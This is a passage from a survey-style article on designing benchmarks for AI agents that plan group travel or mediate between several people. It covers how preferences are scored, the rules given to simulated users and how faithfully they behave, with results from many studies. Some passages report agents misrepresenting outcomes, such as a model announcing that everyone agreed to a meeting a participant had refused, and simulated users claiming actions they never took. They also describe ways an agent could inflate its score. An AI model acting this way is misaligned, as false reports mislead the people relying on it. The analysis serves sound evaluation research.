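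A designer can separate the two by also logging which preferences each traveller has disclosed. Suppose B mentioned the noodles, but C never mentioned hotpot. Then the travellers disclosed 5 of the 6 effective preferences (83.3%), and the agent recorded 4 of those 5 (80%). If the agent never correctly guesses an undisclosed preference, recall is the product of these two shares, 66.7%.

### Dropping a preference or replacing it

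B gave up a refusal without replacing it. Other compromises, such as raising a budget, replace the old value with a new one. An agent that still has the old budget in its table does lose credit under Preference Completeness, because its entry no longer matches the effective value.

For other fields, it's less clear which kind of change has happened. Cheng and colleagues tell the agent that a user's agreement to compromise "means removing that preference from the table." By this rule, a traveller who insisted on flying and then accepts the train no longer has any transport requirement. But in their example of the hidden marker, after a traveller agrees to switch to high-speed rail, it is listed as a mode they *insist* on.

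The mismatch affects two scores. An agent that follows its instructions leaves the field empty, so it misses an entry in the effective table. A plan that uses the train earns the points for fulfilling a must, although the traveller only agreed to put up with the train. A better rule would be to remove the old requirement and add nothing, unless the traveller expresses a new wish or the field has to contain a value, as with a budget.

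### Changes that are not compromises

People also say new things about what they want without conceding anything. *ACCORD* (2026) is a benchmark in which an agent shops or books travel for one simulated user, with 100 scenarios of each type. It is useful here because its preferences come to light in four different ways:

- **Withheld preferences** exist from the start, but the user reveals them only when asked. A runner might not mention a shoe size until the agent wants to know it.
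- **Flexible preferences** are wishes the user can partly do without. One shopper wants a protein powder free of genetically modified ingredients, but would still be 4/10 satisfied on this point without it. The user signals flexibility only after the agent reports difficulty.
- **Unachievable preferences** have a fallback. The same shopper wants strawberry flavour, and will settle for vanilla on learning that strawberry isn't available.
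- **Triggered preferences** form during the conversation. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may want them once the agent describes a shoe that has them.

When a user reveals a withheld preference, the agent should add it to its table, but what the user wants hasn't changed. A flexible preference doesn't change either, because it allows for partial satisfaction from the start. The fallback looks more like a compromise, since the user accepts something else, but the user is giving way to the shop's stock and not to another person. If a group benchmark counted giving way to stock and giving way to a person both as compromises, an agent could look like a good mediator merely by reporting that things were sold out.

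Triggered preferences are harder to classify because the designers write them in advance, although the user isn't supposed to have them yet. *ACCORD* scores them even if the agent never mentions the relevant feature, so a runner who never hears of carbon-fibre plates counts as dissatisfied on that point. A designer could instead wait until such a preference forms before adding it to the effective table. This seems closer to how people think, but it would let an agent protect its score by telling users less.

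Scores also vary by type of preference. In the travel scenarios, the strongest agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.88 out of 1 on withheld preferences, but 0.61 on unachievable ones and 0.65 on triggered ones. In the shopping scenarios, it scored 0.23 on triggered preferences. Its 0.93 for flexible preferences in travel isn't directly comparable, because users give partial credit when the agent fails to satisfy those preferences.

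Changes of mind and misunderstandings are two further kinds of change that *ACCORD*'s four do not cover. The museum example shows how each kind should affect the records.

| Event | Effective preferences | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Late disclosure: asked about food, B mentions noodles | No change | Add the noodles |
| Compromise: B accepts the museum at the agent's request | Remove B's refusal | Remove B's refusal |
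| Change of mind: B hears about a new exhibition and now wants to go | Remove B's refusal and add the new wish | Make the same changes |
| Misunderstanding: the agent had noted hotpot as a must for A, who explains that it would merely be nice | No change | Correct the strength |

The original preferences stay the same in every row. A compromise and a change of mind can alter the effective table in similar ways, so the table alone won't show whether the agent resolved a conflict or B lost interest in it. A log that records the old value, the new value and the request that led to the change can distinguish the two. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding simulated users to retract a preference unless the agent asks for a compromise. This makes scoring cleaner, but the agent never has to deal with a traveller who changes plans unprompted.

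Agents are likely to misunderstand travellers in GroupTravelBench because they have to judge the strength of a preference from the traveller's tone. "I'd rather not, but I can live with it" expresses a mild dislike, while "absolutely not" is a refusal. An agent that mistakes a mild dislike for a refusal may spend several rounds negotiating over something the traveller would have tolerated.

### Attributing each wish to the right person

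A record can contain all the right wishes but attribute some to the wrong people. If the agent in the museum example had listed the hike under A instead of B, its recall would fall from 66.7% to 50%. A scorer that pooled all the wishes would not detect the error, since the hike would still be on the list.

Memory systems, which extract facts from long conversations and store them for an agent to look up later, can cause this kind of confusion. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *GroupMemBench* that existing systems assume a single user and resolve contradictions by overwriting the older statement. Suppose A, B and C state their views on the museum in that order. A system that kept one entry for "the user" would replace A's "must" with B's refusal, and then replace that with C's mild liking.

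They tested eight search and memory systems on simulated workplace chats in four industries, with 30,000 messages each. Every question came from a named employee, because the right answer to a question such as "When is my report due?" depends on who is asking. The best system answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. On questions phrased in the first person, the best memory system and a plain search by meaning over the raw messages both scored 46.9%. No system got more than 27.1% right on questions about decisions that had changed. An ordinary keyword search averaged 43.2%, ahead of four of the five memory systems.

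These figures are low partly because Yang, Lai and colleagues kept only questions that a basic search-based agent failed to answer. The results are therefore better for comparing systems than for estimating how often they fail in practice. Most of the errors came from not finding the relevant message. That is less of a problem in a planning chat of 25 rounds, which an agent can usually read in full, than for an assistant that looks after a group for months.

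Models have some trouble with short conversations as well. In *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) took existing conversations between one customer and a booking system and inserted remarks by a second person. The remarks didn't change what the customer wanted, so the correct list stayed the same. Joint goal accuracy still fell for all five models tested, for example from 57.8% to 54.3% for GPT-4o. The drop is small and the models are old, but the second speaker had no wishes of their own to track, which makes this an easier case than a group of friends who disagree.

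### Ways to read the agent's beliefs

The table that GroupTravelBench makes its agents write is convenient because it covers every field and a program can score it. But the agent writes it on instruction and may plan from something other than what it wrote. A designer can also ask the agent questions or infer its beliefs from its actions.

A designer can ask the agent about the points that matter, such as whether C would eat hotpot, but the question also gives the agent a reason to think about C and hotpot. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, note that asking people about their beliefs can affect what they do next. With language models, designers can easily avoid this by asking in a separate context window. For a group chat, they can copy the conversation, question the agent in the copy and let the original continue without the question.

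Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the answers are complete. They gave models medical cases and asked in one window how likely a diagnosis was, and in another what to do. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the diagnosis, knowing its decision as well wouldn't help predict whether the patient had the condition. The decisions did help, so the models had relevant information that their answers left out. For the strongest models, though, the discrepancy was small.

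Inferring beliefs from actions has the opposite problem. If the final plan includes hotpot, the agent may not have known about C's refusal, may have known and decided that A's enjoyment was worth it, or may have known and failed to use the information. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found cases of the last kind in a much simpler setting, a small maze described in text. In three examples, the model gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

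They also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations and calculated how much worse its moves were than the best move given those beliefs. Letting the model reason first reduced the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268. These numbers are uncertain because they depend on an estimate of what the model valued, and that estimate predicted only 45% of its moves in new positions when the model reasoned first. Still, a bad plan is weak evidence that the agent didn't know what people wanted.

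*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to combine these sources. It gives a model many different prompts about the same case and tests whether a single hidden value can explain all the answers. In the museum example, a designer could ask one copy of the agent to list C's dislikes, another to rate a hotpot restaurant for C, and a third to choose where C should eat. If all the answers fit a refusal of hotpot, it's reasonable to say the agent believes C refuses it. Testing all 97 preferences in each task this way would take too many prompts, but testing a sample would show how far to trust the table.

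### Whether the table changes the agent

Requiring the agent to fill in a table may also affect how it behaves. In GroupTravelBench, the table works like a questionnaire. The instructions state that every field may have a value, and the agent is supposed to ask about specific fields and skip those already filled. Without such a list, an agent might never ask how many hours a day someone is willing to be active. Preference Completeness therefore measures how well an agent elicits preferences when it knows which ones to look for, and the same agent could do worse in an ordinary group chat.

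Cheng and colleagues didn't test their agents without the table, so the size of this effect is unknown. An agent given a questionnaire may still ask few questions. Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode averaged only half a round of conversation before it produced a plan, and its Preference Completeness was 18.

The closest experiment is in *ACCORD*, where one version of the prompt made agents declare before every step whether they were uncertain about a relevant preference. If they were, they had to ask the user before doing anything else. In the travel scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent more messages (7.5 per task instead of 4.5), but its score hardly changed (0.816 compared with 0.810). Llama-3.1-70B asked so many questions that it ran out of turns, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. Filling in a table differs from declaring uncertainty because the table tells the agent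 what to ask about. But the experiment shows that a reporting requirement can greatly change an agent's behaviour, and that the effect varies between models.

To measure the effect of the table, a designer can run the same tasks with and without it. The designer then has to measure the agents' beliefs the same way in both versions, for example by asking a copy of each agent to fill in the table after the conversation ends.

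## Setting the rules for simulated users and the conversation

An agent can learn only what the simulated users tell it, so the rules for when they speak and when they give way largely determine what a benchmark measures. Elicitation scores would not separate skilled agents from unskilled ones if the boyfriend on the Hainan trip gave his whole table of preferences in his first message, or if he ignored every question.

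### A simulated traveller's instructions

In GroupTravelBench, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays all the travellers. Each traveller has separate instructions containing a role, their complete preferences and an attitude to compromise. Travellers see the group chat but not the agent's reasoning or tool calls.

Under the instructions, a traveller speaks only to answer the agent's questions, object to any proposal that violates a strong preference, ask the agent for facts such as a ticket price, respond to requests for a compromise, or briefly acknowledge information. Otherwise, the traveller passes. Cheng and colleagues add further rules, most of which sacrifice some realism for a cleaner measurement.

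| Rule for the traveller | What it protects | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal preferences only when asked, or to object to a proposal | Credit for elicitation goes to agents that ask | People often volunteer what they care about |
| Say "anything is fine" about matters not in the table | The set of true preferences stays fixed | People form opinions when somebody asks |
| Sound firm about strong preferences and mild about weak ones | The agent can work out the strength | Polite people understate, and others exaggerate |
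| Copy the names of places and dishes exactly | A program can match the agent's record to the table | People say "that big temple by the sea" |
| Make no planning suggestions and address only the agent | The plan is the agent's own work | Friends plan together and argue with each other |
| Never claim to have looked anything up | Travellers don't invent fares or timetables | People turn up with links and prices |

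The rule that simulated users may not volunteer information probably affects scores most. An agent that listens well but asks little might do fine with talkative friends but would do badly with these users. As a compromise, the simulated traveller in UserBench volunteers a preference when the conversation stalls.

The ban also leaves agents a way to discover strong preferences without asking about them. Travellers must object to anything that violates a strong preference, so an agent can describe a draft itinerary in the chat and wait for complaints. Nanshan Temple would come up even if the agent never asked about temples. The benchmark needn't forbid this, because a sensible human organiser does the same. But it wouldn't reveal mild dislikes, which travellers mention only when asked.

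The tone rule makes the agent's job easier than it looks. The traveller's instructions give sample phrases for each strength of preference, such as "cannot exceed" for a firm limit and "avoid if possible" for a mild dislike. The agent's instructions contain many of the same phrases, along with the strength each one indicates, so the agent can often match what the traveller says to a listed phrase. Sharing the phrases makes the records easier to score, but it leaves open whether the agent would understand someone who says "I'm not really a temple person" and means "never".

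Simulated users can have their own tools for looking things up and taking actions. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing customer service agents with one simulated user at a time, gives that user tools for tasks such as logging in or cancelling an exam. The tools return prepared replies, including realistic error messages, so the user can report an error it received instead of inventing one. A group benchmark could use the same method to let a simulated traveller find a cheaper flight.

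Under these rules, simulated travellers answer the twentieth question as readily as the first, so an agent can ask more questions than real people would tolerate and still get answers.

### Limits on compromise

The designers mark some travellers as unwilling, and these travellers politely refuse any request to give up a strong preference. Willing travellers tend to agree until they have compromised twice. The software then rewrites their instructions so that they refuse any further requests.

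The limit stops the agent from resolving every conflict by asking the same person to give way. Suppose a father is the only member of a family of six who is willing to compromise. Without a limit, the agent could ask him to accept the temple, then the early starts, then the spicy food and the higher budget. The scores would barely reflect the burden on him, because a refusal he has dropped no longer counts. With the limit, the agent can get only two concessions from him and has to settle other conflicts by splitting the group or choosing between people's wishes.

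A limit of two compromises is crude, though, because a small one counts as much as a large one. If an agent asks the father to compromise first on a mild dislike of seafood and then on his choice of hotel, he will refuse to compromise on the temple. The agent can't foresee this because its instructions don't mention the limit. Telling the agent about the limit, or counting strong preferences double, would be fairer. The limit has hardly mattered so far, since across four agents only about 2% of tasks had two or more compromises from the whole group.

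Willing travellers also tend to agree even if the agent just asks, without explaining the problem carefully or offering anything in return. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent notices a conflict and asks a willing person, but not whether it can persuade someone.

ProMediate leaves more room for persuasion. Liu and colleagues instruct each party to seek the best outcome for itself while being willing to find a middle ground. They also suggest strategies, which the parties may ignore, and don't fix the number of concessions, so a good argument can affect the outcome. However, the designer can't specify in advance who should yield on what, and a party may give way because the language model playing it tends to be agreeable.

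### Conflict styles

Liu and colleagues vary how stubborn the parties are by giving the whole group one of three styles from research on conflict. *Competing* parties take firm positions and put their own interests first. *Avoiding* parties sidestep contentious topics and settle the easy ones first. *Accommodating* parties are open to other views and cooperate when necessary. In a fourth condition, the group is given no style.

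Accommodating and avoiding groups are labelled easy, groups without a style medium, and competing groups hard. The table shows how many percentage points agreement rose from the start to the end of the conversation. The "social" mediator has instructions based on mediation theory, while the generic one has only basic guidance.

| Style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
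| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| None assigned | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

In the column without a mediator, competing groups made the least progress, which supports the labels. But groups that agree easily aren't necessarily easy to mediate. Avoiding groups did better with no mediator than with either one, perhaps because the mediators raised topics that the parties were content to postpone. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be noise.

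SoCRATES uses the same styles, and accommodating parties are among the hardest for its mediators to help. Mediators' scores fell by 13.8 to 66.8 points with accommodating parties and by 18.9 to 64.1 with competing ones, compared with the basic version of the scenarios. The results don't necessarily contradict each other, because Yun and colleagues score the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes, and accommodating parties may leave little to remove. Benchmark designers should therefore specify whether a difficulty label describes the parties' task or the agent's.

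Giving everyone the same style also excludes the common situation in which one pushy person faces several accommodating ones, so ProMediate can't show whether a mediator would protect the quieter side. GroupTravelBench does mix willing and unwilling travellers, and SoCRATES mixes temperaments, for example by pairing a calm party with an easily angered one.

### Who speaks next

The rules for taking turns determine whether a benchmark can test timing, discretion or attention to quiet people.

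| Benchmark | Who speaks next | What it can test | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupTravelBench | The traveller the agent tags, otherwise everyone in rotation | Choosing whom to ask, and spotting conflicts in an open chat | Staying silent, and keeping confidences |
| Muses-Bench | Every user can write to the agent in each turn | Deciding what to pass on, and to whom | Choosing when to interrupt |
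| ProMediate | The mediator if it steps in, otherwise the most motivated party | Timing, and drawing out quiet people | Keeping confidences |
| SoCRATES | The parties in rotation, with a chance for the mediator to step in each time | Timing | Noticing that somebody can't get a word in |

In GroupTravelBench, the agent may tag only one person per message, and only to ask a question, so it must decide whose answer matters most. Everyone reads the reply, so a traveller who worries about money has to state a spending limit in front of the group, whereas a real organiser might ask privately.

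Yang and colleagues designed Muses-Bench around private sessions. In each turn, users write to the agent separately. The agent sees all their messages along with a shared context, such as a calendar, and decides what to add to that context for others to see. Each user then receives an update with only the results of their own requests and any shared information they are allowed to see. For example, if one employee can't meet on Thursday because of a medical appointment, a discreet agent could move the meeting without telling colleagues why.

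Not every Muses-Bench scenario uses this cycle. When users give conflicting instructions, the agent sees all of them at once and replies once, so the result depends on its judgement rather than on conversation. The scenarios on confidential information do continue for several rounds. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a test that stopped after one reply would have missed nearly all of the leaks.

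ProMediate leaves the order of speakers open. Before each turn, the mediator decides whether to step in. If it does, no party speaks that turn. Otherwise, each party privately generates a few short thoughts, a model rates how motivated each party is to speak, and the party with the highest rating turns its thought into a message. A party with little motivation can stay silent for a long time, and an attentive mediator should notice. In SoCRATES, the fixed rotation guarantees everyone a turn. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), three participants write whenever they like, and a facilitator can join in without being asked.

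An agent in GroupTravelBench can't skip its turn; it must ask, mediate, look something up or produce the plan. The benchmark therefore can't detect whether an agent talks too much or too soon, and language models seem inclined to speak too soon. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people hold 35 unscripted group chats, some about research and others about planning a trip or event. The participants then wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped their group and marked where in the chat they would have wanted each one.

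Language models that saw the whole transcript placed a message at some participant's ideal point 57.8% of the time. When they had to decide live, turn by turn, this fell to 19.0%. They spoke before any participant would have welcomed the message in 46.4% of cases, and after everyone's acceptable period had passed in only 1.0%. People who hadn't been in the chats did only slightly better live, with 23.7% of messages at an ideal point and 39.7% too early.

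The live scores are low partly because the models were compared unfairly with participants who chose their ideal points in hindsight. Even without hindsight, though, an unbiased guesser would be late about as often as early. When the models explained why they spoke, 93% of their justifications were simply that the message was relevant, and they almost never considered waiting. A designer who cares about timing should let the agent choose not to speak, and ask more than one person when the agent ought to speak. Participants agreed unanimously on the ideal point for only 30% of messages, although for 77% some stretch of the chat suited everyone.

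### Telling the agent everything, or only what it asks for

Designers can also vary how much users reveal at the start. Half of the 216 meeting scenarios in Muses-Bench use *full disclosure*, in which participants state their availability upfront and the agent has to combine the information correctly. The other half use *partial disclosure*, in which participants reveal some constraints only when the agent asks, so the agent must also notice what is missing.

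Most agents do worse under partial disclosure. GLM-5.3, the best at scheduling, found a valid time in 85.2% of full-disclosure scenarios and 75.0% of partial-disclosure ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 66.4% to 59.3% and needed about one more turn. GPT-4o-mini, however, succeeded about half the time in both conditions. Its main difficulty was probably combining the constraints, since having them all at the start didn't help.

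GroupTravelBench has only partial disclosure. It would be easy to make a full-disclosure version by giving the agent everyone's table at the start. This would show how good the agent's plans could be if elicitation were perfect.

### Round limits, summaries and stopping

GroupTravelBench allows 15 rounds for easy tasks, 20 for medium and 25 for hard, and requires the agent to summarize every three, four or five rounds. At each summary, the agent updates its table of preferences, then posts a message that must address a conflict, ask for missing information or deliver the plan. The summaries keep a conversation from drifting, but because they are compulsory, the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would review the conversation unprompted.

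Many agents finish too early for either rule to matter. GPT-5.1 had the longest conversations, averaging 8.9 rounds. Qwen3.6-Max averaged 2.2 rounds and Qwen3.5-Flash 1.3, so they usually produced a plan before the first summary was due. Raising the limits would do little for agents that stop asking questions this early.

An episode in GroupTravelBench can end in three ways:

- The agent outputs a plan in the required format.
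- The rounds run out. The software then orders the agent to write a plan from what it knows and allows three attempts.
- The software detects a malfunction, such as the same tool call three times with identical inputs, or a traveller who keeps passing after the agent has asked a question.

The malfunction rule affected some agents far more than others. Loops of repeated tool calls ended about 27% of Qwen3.5-Plus's runs and 13% of Qwen3.6-Max's. Such a loop is a failure, but it is weak evidence about how well an agent deals with people, so designers should record why each episode ended.

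A SoCRATES conversation ends when all the parties signal agreement, when one walks away or after 100 turns. Yun and colleagues added these rules because language models otherwise tend to keep talking after they have agreed, or to repeat the same arguments. The possibility of a walkout also means that a clumsy mediator risks losing a party before reaching an agreement. In GroupTravelBench, by contrast, a traveller can't drop out of the trip, however badly the agent behaves.

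### When the first plan is final

Cheng and colleagues end the episode at the agent's first complete plan to simplify the evaluation and to keep heavy user involvement from confusing the results. The rule makes sense because, if travellers could comment on plans, an agent could skip its questions, submit a rough plan and learn what people wanted from their complaints.

Revision is a large part of real planning, but GroupTravelBench can't test whether an organiser can change one afternoon without ruining somebody else's evening. Travellers also have no chance to point out obvious mistakes, such as a missing journey between two places.

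Muses-Bench meetings also end when the agent announces a result. In one transcript, Llama-3-70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30. Rupert, a required participant, replied that he could only manage 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of critical system maintenance. The model announced that everyone agreed on 10:30, listed Rupert as attending and closed the conversation. The scorer can mark this as a failure, but Rupert gets no chance to object to the announcement. Under the SoCRATES rule, his refusal to signal agreement would have kept the discussion open.

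A designer could keep most of the advantages of a single plan and still test revision. The software would save and score the first plan, let each traveller raise one objection, then score the revised plan separately. The first score would still reward careful questions, and the difference between the two scores would measure how well the agent responds to criticism.

### Tools that give repeatable answers

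To keep results comparable over time, Cheng and colleagues saved 253,533 real replies from the benchmark's ten tools. When the agent calls a tool, the software looks for a saved call with exactly the same inputs. If there is none, it gives a language model the eight most similar calls as examples, and the model writes a plausible reply.

A slightly different search radius is enough to prevent an exact match. Only 37.7% of GPT-5.1's calls matched a saved record, compared with 66.8% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. In an average task, GPT-5.1 therefore received about five real replies and eight imitated ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro received about 23 real and 11 imitated.

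Using imitated replies seems to have had little effect on average scores. Cheng and colleagues reran four agents with live services answering the calls that had no saved record. Utility per traveller changed by at most 0.07 points, and the average of the other four measures by at most 0.55. But the comparison doesn't show that individual replies were accurate. An imitated reply could include a train that doesn't exist, and an agent that booked it would have no way to detect the error.

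Imitated replies are also repeatable only while the models behind them stay the same. Cheng and colleagues set the imitating model to vary its wording as little as possible, and they log its replies without adding them to the store of real records. Two differently worded searches for the same train could still return different fares. Saving the imitated replies in a second store and checking new ones against it would make the simulated world more consistent.

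## Checking simulated users against their instructions and against people

A rule for simulated users protects the scores only if the language model playing the user follows it. For example, if the boyfriend on the Hainan trip invents a fear of boats, the agent may drop the sailing port that his table lists as a must-see.

Researchers use "simulator fidelity" to mean either *obedience*, how closely a simulated user follows its instructions, or *realism*, how closely it behaves like a real person. The two can conflict. GroupTravelBench has a rule against volunteering preferences, so a chattier traveller would be more realistic but less obedient. A designer mainly needs obedience to compare agents under equal conditions, but also needs realism to predict how an agent would do with real families.

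### How often simulated users break their instructions

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tests whether simulated customers obey their instructions, using 375 customer service tasks built on τ²-bench. GPT-5.5 was always the agent, and seven language models played the customer. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's instructions into about six checks, each with a quote from the passage it came from, and later graded the conversations against them. A conversation counts as obedient only if the customer passes every check that applies.

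| Model playing the customer | Agent's mean reward (out of 100) | Obedient conversations (%) | Cost per conversation (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7 | 84.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0 | 75.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0 | 75.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4 | 59.9 | 1.4 |

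The agent's mean reward varied by 15.2 points, although the agent itself had not changed. On the retail tasks alone, the mean ranged from 58.8 to 88.6.

The agent's reward is also a poor indicator of how well a simulator follows its instructions. The agent did about equally well with customers played by Qwen3.6-35B and by Gemini-3.5-Flash, but the Qwen customers broke an instruction in 39% of conversations and the Gemini customers in 14%. Across all seven models, the simulated customer broke an instruction in 24.4% of the episodes in which the agent succeeded.

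Early disclosure was the most common fault. Under their instructions, simulated customers should wait until the agent asks for a piece of information, but one customer opened the conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number. Jain and Sandhu counted 480 cases of early disclosure and 134 in which the customer departed from the goal, for example by stopping too soon. Departing from the goal lowered the agent's success rate by 51.5 points on average, so a designer would probably notice it in the results. Early disclosure lowered the success rate by only 4.3 points, and with some simulators the rate went up. But when the agent succeeded with customers who disclosed too much, it earned the same reward with 1.06 fewer tool calls and 0.26 fewer questions on average.

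Early disclosure would be a bigger problem in a group benchmark that scores elicitation, because every preference a traveller volunteers can directly raise the score.

Some customers also claimed to have done things they hadn't. One, played by Gemma-26B, said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool to do it. The equivalent in GroupTravelBench would be a traveller who agrees to a compromise but omits the hidden marker.

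Designers should look at the faults separately, because a single score for following instructions depends heavily on which faults it includes. When Jain and Sandhu removed the checks on early disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B fell from fourth to last. A benchmark about elicitation needs a simulator that can avoid disclosing information too early, while one about negotiation may depend more on a simulator that sticks to its goal.

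The published scores are probably a little too high. A program compared the telecom customers' tool calls with the actions they were supposed to take and found 54 conversations in which the customer skipped one. In 23 of these, the customer still passed every check. The same model wrote the checks and graded the conversations, and only one person reviewed a sample of its work.

Errors are more likely in group episodes, because several simulated users all have to follow their instructions. If each traveller had the best rate in the table, 86.4%, and their errors were independent, all the travellers in a group of four would follow their instructions in only 56% of episodes, and all those in a group of six in 42%. The true figures could be higher, because each traveller says less than a lone customer does, or lower, because the rules for group chats are more complicated.

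### Checking replies against the hidden profile

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler check that suits any benchmark with written preferences. Its agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone, such as booking a restaurant, and can ask the phone's owner about anything they can't infer from past activity. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the owner, using a hidden profile with 92 entries and a few details about the current task, such as how many people are coming to dinner.

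The researchers read all 89 question-and-answer pairs from four agents and judged each reply on two points:

- **Grounding:** every fact in the reply comes from the profile or the task details. Honestly declining to answer is fine if they don't cover the question.
- **Scope:** the reply answers everything the agent asked and adds nothing else.

They found that 86 of the 89 replies (96.6%) passed on both scope and grounding. In the one scope failure, the agent asked for the date, party size and restaurant, and the owner also gave the time. In both grounding failures, the agent asked an unnecessary question that the simulated owner had no prepared answer to, so the model made one up. The GroupTravelBench rule that travellers say "anything is fine" about matters outside their table should prevent some of these made-up answers.

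This result isn't directly comparable with those of Jain and Sandhu, because it counts replies and theirs count whole conversations. If 3.4% of replies are faulty and the faults are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has about an even chance of containing at least one. The sample is also small. With 3 failures in 89 replies, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%.

### Comparing simulated customers with people

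*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures the realism of 31 simulated users by comparing them with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. Three separate batches of people covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

The *User-Sim Index* is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four concern the user's behaviour: the style of the messages, how much information they contain, how the user deals with uncertainty, and how the user reacts when things go wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated users and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares how simulated users and people rate the agent after the conversation.

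The four behaviour scores come from comparing simple rates, such as the share of messages containing polite words:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \cdot \frac{2\,\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

Here $M$ is the rate for the simulated users and $H$ is the rate for people, and equal rates would give a similarity of 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so the similarity is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or 47.6.

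The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human scored lower, from 46.9 to 67.2.

The simulated customers wrote longer messages than people and were more cooperative. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers often gave a name, an email address and an order number at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while the simulated customers tended to suggest another approach politely.

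Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the agent in "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. Its success rate was lower with the specialised models. The researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

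In these tasks, a simulated customer who waits for the agent to ask for details such as the order number is both following the instructions and behaving more like the people in the study. It's less clear that this applies to group travel, where people discuss their own wishes with friends instead of reading out account details.

It is also hard to make a simulator more realistic by describing people's behaviour in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues wrote such a prompt for GPT-5-mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features of the simulator's behaviour became more like people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

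The index compares averages, so a simulator could match the average politeness of a mixed group without producing anyone as curt or as effusive as its most extreme members. The people were also acting out written instructions, with no refund of their own at stake, so even they may have been more patient than real customers.

Simulated travellers' ratings of a plan may not show how much people would like it. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and also gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. People's ratings can add information that an automatic check misses. In 70.6% of the conversations that got no reward from τ-bench's automatic check, people considered the task successful.

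### Which people a simulated user resembles

A simulated user can also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. In five trial runs with a simulated customer, the agent had always failed the hardest tasks and always completed the easiest. The study grouped participants by country and, within the United States, by age and dialect. Most groups had about 40 people. Each person did four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

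Because of how the researchers chose the tasks, the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With Americans it was 45.2%. These figures look close, but large errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out:

- On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people.
- On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

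Across all six levels, the average gap was 15.1 percentage points. Some of the gap at the hardest level is probably due to chance, since an agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row. Chance doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% as easily, although that drop is based on only three tasks.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Results with simulated customers also differed more from results with real people for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average gap of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Differences between countries were not statistically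 significant.

Any group benchmark that measures fairness needs simulated users who differ in how they speak, as real people do. If one model plays a grandfather and his granddaughter in nearly the same voice, the benchmark can't show whether the agent understands one of them better than the other. Equal scores for the two would then be weak evidence that the agent would treat the members of a real family equally.

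Simulated users can also mislead a designer about what needs fixing. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. When people were at fault, they had often misunderstood something or only partly followed an instruction. A designer who saw only the simulated failures might work on how the agent carries out requests and neglect how it handles confused requests.

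As in UserProxyBench, the choice of model for the simulated user mattered. When Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with four simulators, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

All four studies have one user per conversation. They can show that a simulator talks too much or too politely, but not whether several simulated users together behave like a group of people.

### Replacing the users in a group benchmark

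Yang and colleagues provide the most direct multi-user evidence. In the main Muses-Bench experiments, DeepSeek-V3 played the office staff in the meeting and confidential-information scenarios. Yang and colleagues reran three agents with GPT-4o-mini playing the staff instead. The table shows the percentage of meetings that each agent scheduled successfully.

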